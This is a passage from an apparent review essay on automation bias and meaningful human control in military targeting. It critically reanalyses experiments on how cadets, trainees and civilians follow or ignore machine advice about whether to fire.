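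The difference between the aids fits the idea that a recommendation lets people stop looking at the scene. Someone given a list of distances still has to compare them, and might notice that something is wrong while doing so. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add that information automation leaves the operator to judge how good each option is, while decision automation makes that judgment for the operator. They also suspect that people who get recommendations stop thinking of alternatives that the software didn't offer.

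With the low form of decision automation, participants could see every possible pairing and still did badly when the ranking was wrong. Schwarz worries about the options that a list omits, but this result suggests that a complete list can also mislead people if it ranks the options.

Judging how good each option is was a tactical question in Rovira's experiment, but it is the moral part of a moral decision. Software that ranks possible strikes has to weigh civilian lives against military gains, even if nobody explicitly set the weights. An operator who accepts the top-ranked strike also accepts that weighting, perhaps without knowing it exists. This is only an inference from Rovira's results, because her participants weren't weighing anyone's life and every trial had a correct answer.

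Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend automating the gathering and analysis of information as far as necessary, but automating decisions only moderately unless the software is almost perfectly reliable. The US Army's THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, doesn't fit this advice very well. They describe it as having fairly high automation of information and decisions but low automation of the action itself, so a person controls the launch after the system has made most of the choices. This may be unavoidable when a missile is minutes away, but it would be a bad model for a strike on a house.

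Operators' decisions probably depend on more than design. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) gave 100 people an imperfect aid in a simulated command task and linked their susceptibility to bad advice to variants of a single gene. Single-gene findings have often failed to replicate, so the genetic claim deserves some suspicion. But people clearly differ in how readily they follow a machine, and an interface that keeps one operator alert may not work for another.

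### What meaningful human control asks of a design

If design matters this much, governments could require good designs. This requirement is usually called meaningful human control, a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced to the debate over autonomous weapons. The word "meaningful" rules out a person who just presses a button when a light comes on. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the phrase has been very influential but remains ambiguous in theory, in practice and in law.

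Puscas describes three ways to keep control of a weapon. People can limit what it may attack, limit where and when it may operate, or supervise it while it runs. Only supervision needs an operator at a screen. It also needs an interface that lets him monitor the system, understand what it is doing, and override it or switch it off. Puscas warns that adding explanations of the software's reasoning can backfire, because they give a busy operator one more thing to understand.

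Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed a more exact definition of meaningful human control. Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Their "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. A targeting program that can't take account of children in a building would fail the tracking condition, even if a human approved every strike. The definition sets demanding conditions for the whole system but doesn't require a human to fire the weapon.

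Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues interviewed specialists in fields such as military operations, philosophy and engineering using the repertory grid, a method that draws out the distinctions people make by asking them to compare examples. Lo Bue and colleagues report that the experts agreed that both systems and operators need moral sensitivity, but disagreed about what autonomy is and how much a system should do on its own initiative. The disagreement about initiative is important because designers have to decide how much to give the software before they build anything.

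Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2021) tested different ways of dividing work between a human and an artificial agent in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*. Health professionals worked with the agent on a simulated triage task, with too little time and too few resources to treat every patient as the guidelines required. In one design, the agent advised and the human decided about every patient. In another, the two divided the patients between them. In a third, the agent made the decisions and the human supervised and could step in.

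The professionals felt in control of whether the team behaved morally when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, although they said afterwards that the explanations were useful. The researchers suggest that time pressure or too much trust in the agent may explain this. The study was exploratory and measured how much control people felt more than how much they had. But it gives some support to Puscas's worry about explanations, and it counts against designs that rely on busy people reading them.

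Cummings would rather rely on what people decide before they are under pressure. She accepts that humans have to control attacks on moving or unexpected targets for now, because computer vision is too unreliable to identify them, but she doesn't think such hurried control is meaningful. In her Technology and Society article, she proposes "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. At the strategic layer, senior people decide whether a target is legitimate and under what conditions it may be attacked. At the design layer, engineers have to prove that the weapon identifies targets and follows the rules of engagement better than a human would in similar circumstances. She would also end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

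This has the advantage of giving people days to think about moral decisions. It also fits de Melo's finding that people held more firmly to a norm of fairness when they decided beforehand. But Cummings acknowledges that the Belgrade embassy bombing was a failure at the strategic layer, and that engineers don't yet know how to test systems that rely on machine learning for errors in unfamiliar conditions.

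Certification is also harder for a decision support system than for a weapon. Testers can count how often software mistakes a bus for a tank, but they have no similar way to count how often it is wrong about whether a target is important enough to justify killing three bystanders. Rovira's participants also made different mistakes depending on how an aid presented its output, so testers would have to certify the software together with the people who use it, under realistic time pressure.

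### What the views predict

The pessimistic and hopeful views both depend on operators following the machine. If operators ignored it, Arkin's adviser wouldn't restrain anyone and Cummings's moral buffer wouldn't give anyone an excuse. Which view is right depends on which advice operators follow and what they do when it is bad, so evidence that they defer to software doesn't settle the question.

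The pessimistic view depends on operators' choices changing along with how responsible they feel, so the operators who feel least responsible should accept the most harm. If operators rate themselves as less responsible but make the same choices, the most worrying part of the view is wrong.

The hopeful view predicts that operators with good advice will cause less unjustified harm than operators without it, and that the benefit will be greatest when they are rushed, frightened or angry. Arkin's version also depends on operators heeding warnings, because an ethical adviser would give little protection if they followed "fire" but overrode "do not fire". In war, the prediction is that units with better targeting software will kill fewer civilians in comparable attacks and won't cancel that gain by attacking more often.

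If design determines how automation affects moral choices, then two aids with equally accurate software should lead to different choices when one gives facts and the other gives a recommendation. Extra time, or a chance to see the consequences, should also change what operators do. This view is the easiest to protect from contrary evidence, because its supporters can always blame a bad result on a bad interface. They should say in advance which design feature will change people's choices, and in which direction.

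## Does machine advice change a moral choice? The Belgian cadet experiments

Researchers have run very few experiments in which soldiers choose between lives with varying amounts of help from a machine. The closest thing to a research programme comes from Adriana Salatino and Salvatore Lo Bue of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, Arthur Prével of the University of Lille and Emilie Caspar of Ghent University. In three experiments, military cadets, joined by some officers in the last one, played drone operators who could attack or hold fire. The researchers first varied how much the machine helped, then which way its advice leaned, and then how long participants had to decide.

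Salatino and colleagues released the earliest experiment, *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, as a preprint in 2023. The Royal Military Academy lists a version published in *Acta Psychologica* in October 2025. The preprint describes the experiment as a pilot study, meant mainly to test whether the task worked. Its design could have hidden a real influence on the cadets' choices.

### The grid and the arithmetic behind it

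The 31 cadets looked at a radar display of 50 by 50 cells. Each of 100 light grey cells stood for ten allied soldiers, and in two thirds of the trials a white cell marked an enemy. Cadets had 15 seconds to press one key to attack or another to hold fire. They then confirmed or changed their choice.

If the participant held fire, five allies died, while an attack endangered any allies within five cells of the enemy. Allies right next to him had a 0.5 probability of being killed, which fell by 0.1 with each cell of distance. In the moral trials, one, two or three groups of ten allies stood at the same distance from him.

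Holding fire results in five deaths. An attack that puts 20 allies at a 0.1 risk of death kills two of them on average, while one that puts 30 allies at a 0.5 risk kills 15. The table gives the average number of allied deaths from an attack for every combination of risk and number of allies.

| Allies at risk | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.2 | Risk 0.3 | Risk 0.4 | Risk 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
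| 20 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 30 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

Attacking loses fewer lives in seven of the fifteen combinations, and holding fire loses fewer in another seven. The two are equal with ten allies at 0.5.

Comparing average losses means treating a certain loss of five as equal to a gamble that loses five on average. With 30 allies at a risk of 0.1, the average loss from attacking is only three, but a cadet might reasonably prefer a certain loss of five to a small chance of losing many more. The researchers would have counted that choice as not "utilitarian".

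Cadets also did two kinds of easy trial. In one, the enemy had no allies near him, so they should attack. In the other there was no enemy, so they should hold fire. Each block had fifteen trials of each kind, and each cadet did three blocks with different amounts of help:

- With the least help, cadets could click on the enemy to make a blue boundary appear around the danger zone. They could then see who was at risk, but had to work out the expected loss themselves.
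- With the information aid, they also saw the yellow-to-red scale, which had twelve steps.
- With the decision aid, they saw the blue boundary and the "yes" or "no" recommendation instead of the scale. The researchers didn't tell them how the program worked it out.

The information aid may have been close to a recommendation. The table contains eleven different values, and the trials with no allies in danger add a zero, so the scale's twelve steps would be just enough to give each value its own colour. If the researchers used the steps this way, the six lower colours meant that attacking was no worse than holding fire, and the six upper colours meant that it was worse. A cadet who noticed this could have used the colour alone to decide whether to attack.

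The "intelligent system" only had to multiply two numbers and compare the result with five. Its recommendations were always right by the researchers' measure, so a cadet who agreed with it might have deferred to it or done the same multiplication independently.

### Why the attack rate could hardly change

Salatino and colleagues expected cadets to feel less responsible as the machine helped more, and therefore to attack more often. Cadets attacked in 54 per cent of the moral trials, compared with over 99 per cent of the trials with no allies in danger and under 1 per cent of those with no enemy. The amount of help made no significant difference.

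But the attack rate was a poor way to look for an effect. A cadet who obeyed every recommendation would attack in seven or eight of the fifteen moral trials (47 or 53 per cent), depending on what they did about the tie, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. If the advice changed three of a cadet's decisions from holding fire to attacking and three the other way, the attack rate would stay the same.

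The researchers suspect that the rate stayed near half because the cadets could work out the expected losses too easily. That may be part of the explanation, but harder arithmetic wouldn't have solved the problem, because the effects of evenly split recommendations to attack and to hold fire would still tend to cancel out.

The proportion of choices with the lowest expected loss is a better measure, because it counts a change in either direction. Cadets made the lowest-loss choice 94.1 per cent of the time with the least help, 92.6 per cent with the scale and 95.8 per cent with a recommendation. Only the difference between the scale and the recommendation was statistically significant.

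These percentages include the easy trials, which cadets got right more than 99 per cent of the time. In the moral trials alone, they made the lowest-loss choice 84 per cent of the time, averaged over the three amounts of help. The small overall differences could therefore reflect larger ones in the moral trials. A recommendation improved about one and a half decisions out of 45 compared with the scale, and less than one compared with the least help. If all of the improvement over the scale came in the fifteen moral trials, cadets gained about ten percentage points there.

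Salatino and colleagues conclude that the system's input significantly changed the cadets' moral choices, but their results support a narrower claim, that cadets did better by this measure with a recommendation than with a coloured scale. The comparison with the least help, which is needed to tell whether the machine changes a moral choice at all, was inconclusive. The effect of help also did not differ significantly between moral trials and easy ones.

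The result gives some support to the view that design decides the outcome, since two aids based on the same information led to somewhat different choices. The cadets may have found the scale harder to use because it showed the danger of attacking without a reminder that five people would die if they held fire.

Cadets took an average of 4.6 seconds to decide in moral trials, compared with 2.3 seconds when no allies were in danger and 2.8 seconds when there was no enemy. The machine's advice sped them up only when there was no enemy. Copying the recommendation should have made them faster in the moral trials too, so most of them were probably still thinking about the grid.

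Cadets also showed little sign of reluctance to endanger comrades by their own action. Such reluctance would have pushed their attack rate below 47 per cent, but the rate was 54 per cent. The grey squares on the display may not have made cadets feel much reluctance, though. Salatino and colleagues acknowledge that the display was schematic and didn't show the victims as individuals, and that cadets never learned how many people had died.

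### Less responsibility without worse choices

The cadets' sense of responsibility changed much more than their choices did, falling from 84 with the least help to 72 with the coloured scale and 59 with a recommendation. Both drops were statistically significant, but the difference between the two aids fell just short of significance. Operators may therefore feel less responsible even when a machine only gives them information.

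Each cadet gave only one responsibility rating per block, covering both easy and hard trials, so we can't tell whether cadets felt less responsible for endangering allies in particular. Rating whole blocks also makes them easy to compare, and a cadet who has just been given the answers may think it sensible to give a lower rating than last time. The preprint doesn't report whether the order of the blocks varied. If everyone started with the least help and finished with the most, fatigue could also have lowered the ratings.

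Even if the fall in responsibility was real, it didn't come with worse decisions. Cadets felt least responsible when they had a recommendation, but they also chose the option with the lowest expected loss most often in that condition. This seems to count against the pessimistic view, although the recommendations were always good. Advice that would cause unnecessary deaths if followed would be a harder test.

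### An aggressive adviser and a conservative one

The next experiment varied the type of advice. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, describes how cadets again decided whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. They completed one block of trials without AI, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI.

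This time the advice did influence what cadets chose in the moral trials, and the design makes that finding more informative than anything in the grid experiment. When an adviser that leans towards attacking disagrees with one that leans towards holding fire, they can't both be recommending the option with the lowest expected loss, so a cadet who follows each in turn is getting more than help with arithmetic. The attack rate is also a sensible measure here, because each adviser's leaning pushes the rate in a consistent direction.

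The abstract reports this influence but not its size, which matters a great deal. If advice changed one decision in fifteen, it might only have settled cases in which the cadet was already torn, but if it changed most of them, the cadets had more or less handed over the decision. It also matters whether both advisers influenced the cadets equally, since Arkin's hope for a machine that restrains soldiers depends on cadets heeding the conservative one.

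Cadets felt less responsible for their decisions with both the aggressive AI and the cautious one. This is compatible with the idea that people use a machine as an excuse for killing, since holding fire can also cost lives and a cadet might want an excuse for that too. But a fall in felt responsibility is a bad way to tell whether a system is making its users more violent, because a cautious system can also cause it.

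The two experiments gave opposite results on the sense of agency. In the grid experiment, cadets underestimated the average delay before the tone by 119 milliseconds in the moral trials, but by 147 and 146 milliseconds in the two kinds of easy trial, which suggests that they felt less agency over the hard decisions. The later experiment showed the reverse. Salatino and colleagues had expected this from the start, because Moretto, Walsh and Haggard had found in 2011 that a moral context strengthens the sense of agency.

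Salatino and colleagues offer several explanations for the result they didn't expect:

- People tend to claim more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones. An attack in the moral trials always put allies at risk, so cadets may have disengaged from those decisions. But the later experiment also involved a risk of collateral damage, and the effect went the other way.
- Earlier work by Caspar and colleagues had found a weaker sense of agency in young cadets. This can't explain a difference between trial types, because the same cadets did all of them.
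- The computer script had a flaw. It used the three possible delays equally often in each block, but not necessarily equally often in each type of trial. Cadets may have had more long delays in the moral trials, which would have made their estimates longer.

The flaw seems the most plausible of these explanations, but if the script shuffled the delays separately for each cadet, the imbalances should mostly have evened out over 31 people. They would have added up only if many cadets got the same sequence, which can happen when a program starts its random number generator from the same point every time. Salatino and colleagues say new experiments are needed to determine whether the effect was real. It probably wasn't, since the later result reversed it and agreed with the older research.

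The amount of help did not change the delay estimates. Salatino and colleagues suggest that their three conditions may have been too similar for this measure to detect a difference.

### Four seconds to decide

Operators often have little time. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) predicted that time pressure would make people depend more on an AI's advice, and tested this with 36 cadets and officers. In an earlier experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's mistakes when they were rushed.

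The new scenarios were closer to the real drone decisions that worry people. In the moral trials, an attack would eliminate a group of enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could put allied troops in danger. After each decision, participants saw a picture of the outcome, which could be good or bad whichever option they had chosen, and then rated how responsible they felt. They had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the other half, and they made decisions both with and without an AI's recommendation.

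Four seconds is very little time for a decision like this. The cadets in the grid experiment took longer on average, even though they had to consider only one kind of victim.

Participants attacked in 60 per cent of the moral trials, in 96 per cent of the trials in which an attack was clearly justified and in 2 per cent of those in which it clearly wasn't. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI or of time pressure on these rates. The participants' choices therefore didn't support the prediction that rushed people would rely too much on the AI.

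The advice may still have influenced participants' choices. The paper doesn't report which way the AI advised in the moral trials, and if it sometimes recommended attacking and sometimes holding fire, the effects could have cancelled out, as they could have on the grid. Participants also saw the recommendation only after looking at the scenario, when they may have already made up their minds. This order could be a useful safeguard in a real system, but the experiment didn't compare it with showing the advice first.

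Missed deadlines also complicate the four-second results. If participants didn't answer in time, the program moved on to the next trial, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened. People may have run out of time mostly on the scenarios they found hardest, which would leave an easier set of decisions in those results.

Felt responsibility averaged 69 with the AI and 75 without it. Time pressure also lowered it slightly, from 73 to 71, but this effect depended on the type of trial. In the moral trials, the rating fell from 74 to 70 under time pressure.

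The effect of time pressure on responsibility doesn't show that rushed people were shifting responsibility to a machine, because the comparison combines decisions made with and without the AI. It therefore doesn't support the idea that pressure may lead to overreliance on automation, as Salatino and colleagues say it does. People may just have felt less responsible for a decision they had no time to think about, which seems reasonable.

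The AI lowered responsibility ratings by 6 points in this experiment, whereas a recommendation lowered them by 25 in the grid experiment. The smaller number is probably the better guide to how people feel as they decide, because participants gave a rating after every decision rather than after a whole block. But they had also just seen the outcome, and a picture of a disaster may affect someone's rating more than the AI does. In both experiments, people with a machine's help still rated themselves well on the responsible side of the scale.

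The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* describes a very similar experiment, in which cadets and officers decided, under high or low time pressure, whether to bomb a position. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. The AI made participants more likely to make the wrong and morally questionable choices it recommended, but time pressure didn't increase this effect. This suggests that the AI can influence people even if their overall attack rate doesn't show it, and that researchers should count how often people choose what the machine recommended on each trial. Participants also felt less responsible with the AI, especially when rushed, but seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake.

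The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* explains how the researchers chose their moral dilemmas. Five expert officers judged 128 scenarios, which varied in the importance of the target and the likely harm to civilians, buildings and allied troops. They rated 55 of these as morally demanding. Another five officers said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one of them would attack.

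The experts chose to attack only 20 per cent of the time. In the supplement, the researchers call this hesitation and treat it as confirmation that the scenarios were difficult. But the officers may mostly have thought that holding fire was right. If the 20 per cent refers to the fifteen scenarios the researchers kept, exactly one officer out of five wanted to attack in each, which is closer to a consensus than to an even split.

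The time-pressure paper may well have used the same scenarios, since it had the same number of trials of each type. If so, its participants attacked three times as often as the experts, perhaps because they were less experienced or treated the task more like a game. That gap would be much larger than any difference the paper reports between decisions made with and without the AI. A military that wanted fewer questionable strikes might gain more from choosing and training its operators carefully than from changing their software.

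### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

In all three of the team's experiments, cadets received advice from a machine or no advice at all. We therefore can't tell whether they would have responded the same way to advice from a person. If they would have followed a colleague just as readily, the computer had none of the special authority that Cummings attributes to it.

It is also unclear how worried we should be if the same cadet followed the aggressive AI in one block and the conservative AI in another. He might have been deferring to whatever the machine recommended. Or he might have found the dilemmas so evenly balanced that any advice could decide the matter, which would be reasonable. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking cadets for their reasons each time, and by comparing recommendations with and without supporting arguments.

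Even if a machine is no more persuasive than a colleague, its influence could be more uniform. Human advisers have different biases, which partly cancel out across an army, but a program with a slight bias towards attacking would push every crew that uses it in that direction.

Software that only identifies what is in front of a soldier may have less influence. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra ran in 2024, in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes with or without "vision AI". The AI made no significant difference in fairly simple situations where people trusted their own eyes. The Belgian cadets' easy trials are consistent with this, since a machine can change almost nothing when people already get 99 per cent of decisions right. Both results provide little evidence about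 a crowded street seen through a poor camera, where an operator has more reason to want help.

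## When operators follow wrong advice and when they ignore it

Experiments on wrong advice seem to contradict each other. In one, American students changed more than half of their answers when a robot disagreed with them at random. In another, Australian trainee officers were about as accurate with wrong labels on their screens as with correct ones. Part of the difference is probably that people follow advice when they are unsure of what they have seen, but the experiments differed in other ways too. That explanation doesn't carry over easily to moral decisions, where an operator can see everything clearly and still not know what to do.

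### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 undergraduates a simulated drone mission. On each of twelve trials, students saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Half were marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and students had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot, either physically present or projected onto a screen, agreed or disagreed with them. The students then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

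The robot disagreed half of the time, whether or not the student was right, and didn't process the photographs. The researchers had programmed it to warn students that it could make mistakes. They had also shown students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that the students would take the task seriously.

At first, 72.1 per cent of the students' identifications were correct. When the robot disagreed, the students reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications, and accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. They also went against their original identification in 61.9 per cent of decisions about whether to fire. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference.

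The students' accuracy of 53.8 per cent was close to chance, but higher than blind reversals would have produced. If they had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rate, 58.3 per cent, their accuracy would have been 0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583, or about 46 per cent. To reach 53.8 per cent, they must have reversed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, so they still had some sense of which answers were doubtful. The robot's advice contained no information, yet it had a large effect. The same figures imply that students ended up right about 91 per cent of the time when the robot happened to be right and 34 per cent of the time when it happened to be wrong.

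The second experiment gave the same task to 423 American adults online. At first, 65.0 per cent of their identifications were right. They reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell to 41.3 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile. If people had reversed their answers regardless of whether they were right, accuracy would have been about 45 per cent. The lower figure implies that they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but the researchers' statistical model showed the opposite. The figures would be compatible if participants had started with at least 75 per cent right on the trials where the robot disagreed, but that is unlikely because the disagreement was random. People clearly changed their minds a lot, but the exact fall in accuracy is doubtful.

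The robot's appearance mattered little. People reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed with them and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box. The small difference makes the result more relevant to the military, since targeting software is much more like the text box than the humanoid.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but it was partly reasonable. When two observers disagree about a yes-or-no question, the better observer is usually right, so anyone who thought the robot was better at the task had good reason to switch. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was to believe the robot was better without evidence, since they never found out whether an answer was correct. Participants who were confident that they did better than chance could have worked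 out that the robot was guessing, because it disagreed with them half the time, but twelve trials gave them little chance to notice.

In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so the robot could more easily talk them out of firing than into it. This is mildly encouraging for Arkin's idea of a machine that restrains soldiers, but bad advice could also lead operators to let real attackers go. The researchers had told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths.

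### Labels that made no difference

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds. In every clip, a stranger appeared and produced an object, which was a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot anyone with a weapon and to hold fire otherwise. Text labels like those from target-recognition software were correct in some clips, wrong in others and absent from the rest.

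In the first round, 54 trainees watched clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that everything was too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for a second round with 27 new trainees. The labels still had no significant effect.

The table gives their estimates of how labels changed the log-odds of a correct decision, with standard errors in brackets. Each estimate compares one labelling condition with the average of all three.

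| Clips and labelling | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle or camera, correct label | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.30) |
| Rifle or camera, no label | 0.14 (0.21) | −0.55 (0.31) |
| Gun or phone, correct label | 0.44 (0.39) | −0.27 (0.40) |
| Gun or phone, no label | −0.15 (0.34) | 0.29 (0.43) |

None of these estimates is statistically significant, which usually requires an estimate about twice its standard error. The closest is the −0.55 for blurred rifle-or-camera clips without a label. It weakly suggests that trainees did a little better with any label, even a wrong one, but the difference is more likely to be chance than a real benefit.

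The second round could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its 27 trainees made only about 54 decisions in each series for each kind of labelling. By a rough calculation, trainees would have had to do about 14 percentage points better with correct labels than with wrong ones in the rifle-or-camera clips for the difference to reach significance, and nearly 20 points better for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting it. The experiment therefore can't rule out a gap of five or ten points, which would matter a great deal to an army. But it would almost certainly have detected a gap like the 57 points between right and wrong advice in Holbrook's first experiment, so the two studies really do disagree.

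The Australian results are also hard to interpret, because the researchers seem to have mislabelled some of their percentages. They report that in clear footage trainees were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot, and they conclude that trainees hesitated to shoot. But their statistical model implies the opposite. The predicted chance of a correct decision fell from 94 to 32 per cent when a camera replaced a rifle, which means that trainees were shooting people who were holding cameras.

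The percentages make sense if they describe the trainees' own choices instead. About half of the clips called for shooting, so if 96.1 and 68.9 per cent were the accuracies for the two kinds of clip, they would average roughly 82, but the reported overall accuracy is 77.6. That total fits if trainees held fire 207 times, 199 of them correctly, and shot 441 times, 304 of them correctly. In that case the trainees were much too quick to shoot, rather than hesitant. They shot the stranger in 137 of the 336 clips where he or she was unarmed, and held fire in only 8 of the 312 clips where the stranger had a weapon. By the same reconstruction, they shot in 86 of the 166 unarmed clips with blurred footage, or about 52 per cent.

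A breakdown of accuracy by label has a similar problem. The researchers present it as covering only the rifle-or-camera clips, but its figures average 77.6 per cent for clear footage and 69.4 for blurred, which is the overall accuracy for both series combined. Accuracy in the rifle-or-camera clips alone was 61.1 and 49.0 per cent. If the breakdown covers both series, trainees were right in 78.6 per cent of clear clips with correct labels and 75.9 per cent with wrong labels. In blurred footage, they did slightly worse with correct labels (69.4 per cent) than with wrong ones (72.2).

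The labels made little difference however the results are counted. In the corrected figures, trainees got about half of the rifle-or-camera clips wrong when the footage was blurred. They badly needed help, which undermines the idea that they ignored the labels because the task was easy.

They didn't feel that they needed it, though. Most trainees said they had made the right decision even when they hadn't, and they were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear footage. Many also said that they stopped trusting the software once they had seen it make a mistake. For the blurred clips, trainees said in 45.2 per cent of their answers about wrong labels that the label had affected their decision negatively, and in 37.7 per cent of their answers about correct labels that the effect had been positive. Since accuracy hardly varied with the labels, these answers are a poor guide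 to what influenced the trainees.

### Experience, training and aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that falls between these two. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge it by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then made a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden.

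Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how experience affects reliance on AI. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into a single score. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after advice from an algorithm. The chance was 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

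The pattern is plausible, but switching isn't the same as automation bias, because people who switched were sometimes following good advice. The fall at the top of the 0-to-1 scale also depends on relatively few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. A more useful finding is that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of an algorithm's advice, with their accuracy rising from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 when the advice contradicted them. Experience may therefore help people judge when to follow advice, which is more valuable than making them follow it less often.

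The experiment modestly supports the idea that uncertainty makes people follow advice. Switching was about 3.5 percentage points more common in the harder rounds. People who had got every practice question wrong switched over 25 per cent of the time when the advice came from an AI, compared with 18 per cent for people who had got them all right. Most participants had reason to be unsure, since they averaged only 2.65 out of 5 on the practice questions, about what they would have scored by guessing.

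Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, all civilians aged 25 or under with some university education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The reported raw rates, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they include trials in which the advice was right.

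Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI may explain the gap. Cadets did respond sensibly to information about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. But cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice questions right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, and people who are guessing have less reason to resist advice. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, although five questions are a crude measure of skill. The civilians had also taken part three years before the cadets, when fewer people had much experience of AI.

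The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, which it calls algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high. The researchers say they looked at cases where the algorithm's answer contradicted the participant's. But they count 516 trials for the cadets, which is almost exactly the total number of easier trials with an algorithm that the cadets should have had. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include people who were already right, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it. Ignoring good advice can be disastrous, as it was aboard the USS Vincennes, but we can't learn from this experiment how often people do it.

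The Belgian experiments left open whether a computer's advice has more influence than a person's. The cadet study helps answer this because some participants got their advice from a human analyst. Cadets switched after advice from the analyst about as often as after advice from the algorithm, so the computer had no special authority over them.

### How much uncertainty explains

The best evidence that uncertainty matters is that, in Holbrook's experiments, people who gave in when the robot disagreed had started out less confident than those who kept their answer. Among students, average initial confidence was 49 out of 100 for those who gave in and 66 for those who didn't. Among online participants, it was 50 and 67. The students who gave in were no more confident after changing their answer than before, so they weren't simply persuaded that the robot was right.

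The same explanation fits the Australian trainees, but only if what matters is how unsure people feel. Blurring the clips made the trainees less accurate but no less confident, so it was a poor way to test whether uncertainty makes people rely on AI. The blurring may still be realistic, because an operator who mistakes a camera for a rifle doesn't find the scene ambiguous; he thinks he can see a rifle.

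If this is right, advice will often influence the wrong people. Operators who are right but unsure can give up a good decision when the advice is wrong, as Holbrook's students did about half of the time. The operators who most need a correct warning will ignore it because they are sure of their mistaken decision. Better software wouldn't solve this problem by itself, since a radiologist who feels certain about a scan could still ignore good advice.

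Other differences between the two studies could also explain the results:

- Both advisers were wrong about half of the time when they gave an answer, but the trainees could sometimes see the mistakes and the students couldn't. The trainees' own comments suggest that this mattered.
- Holbrook's robot objected after students had answered, and the researchers then asked them to choose again. That may have made them suspect that they had made a mistake. The Australian labels were just there on the screen, and nobody asked the trainees to reconsider.
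- The trainees were training to be officers and most of the students weren't. West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, so training may have contributed here too.

Uncertainty also can't be the only reason people follow wrong advice. The students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions that they could have checked against the gauges in front of them. But they had several things to do at once, while the Australian trainees had one stranger to watch, and some of the trainees complained that the clips were too slow. Operators may follow wrong advice because they can't tell what they are seeing or because they are too busy to check.

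A better experiment would ask trainees what they see and how sure they are before the label appears. It would tell half of them after each clip whether the label was right, and give some of them a second task to do while they watch. If uncertainty is the main reason trainees follow wrong labels, the least confident should follow them most, even when they have no second task. If it matters more whether trainees learn of the labels' mistakes, those who are told about the errors should stop following the labels, however unsure they are.

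### When better information wouldn't settle the matter

In all of the tasks so far, participants had to identify what they were looking at, and once they knew that, they knew what the researchers wanted them to do. Holbrook's task felt morally serious and the Australian study has "ethical decision-making" in its title, but neither required people to weigh one group's lives against another's.

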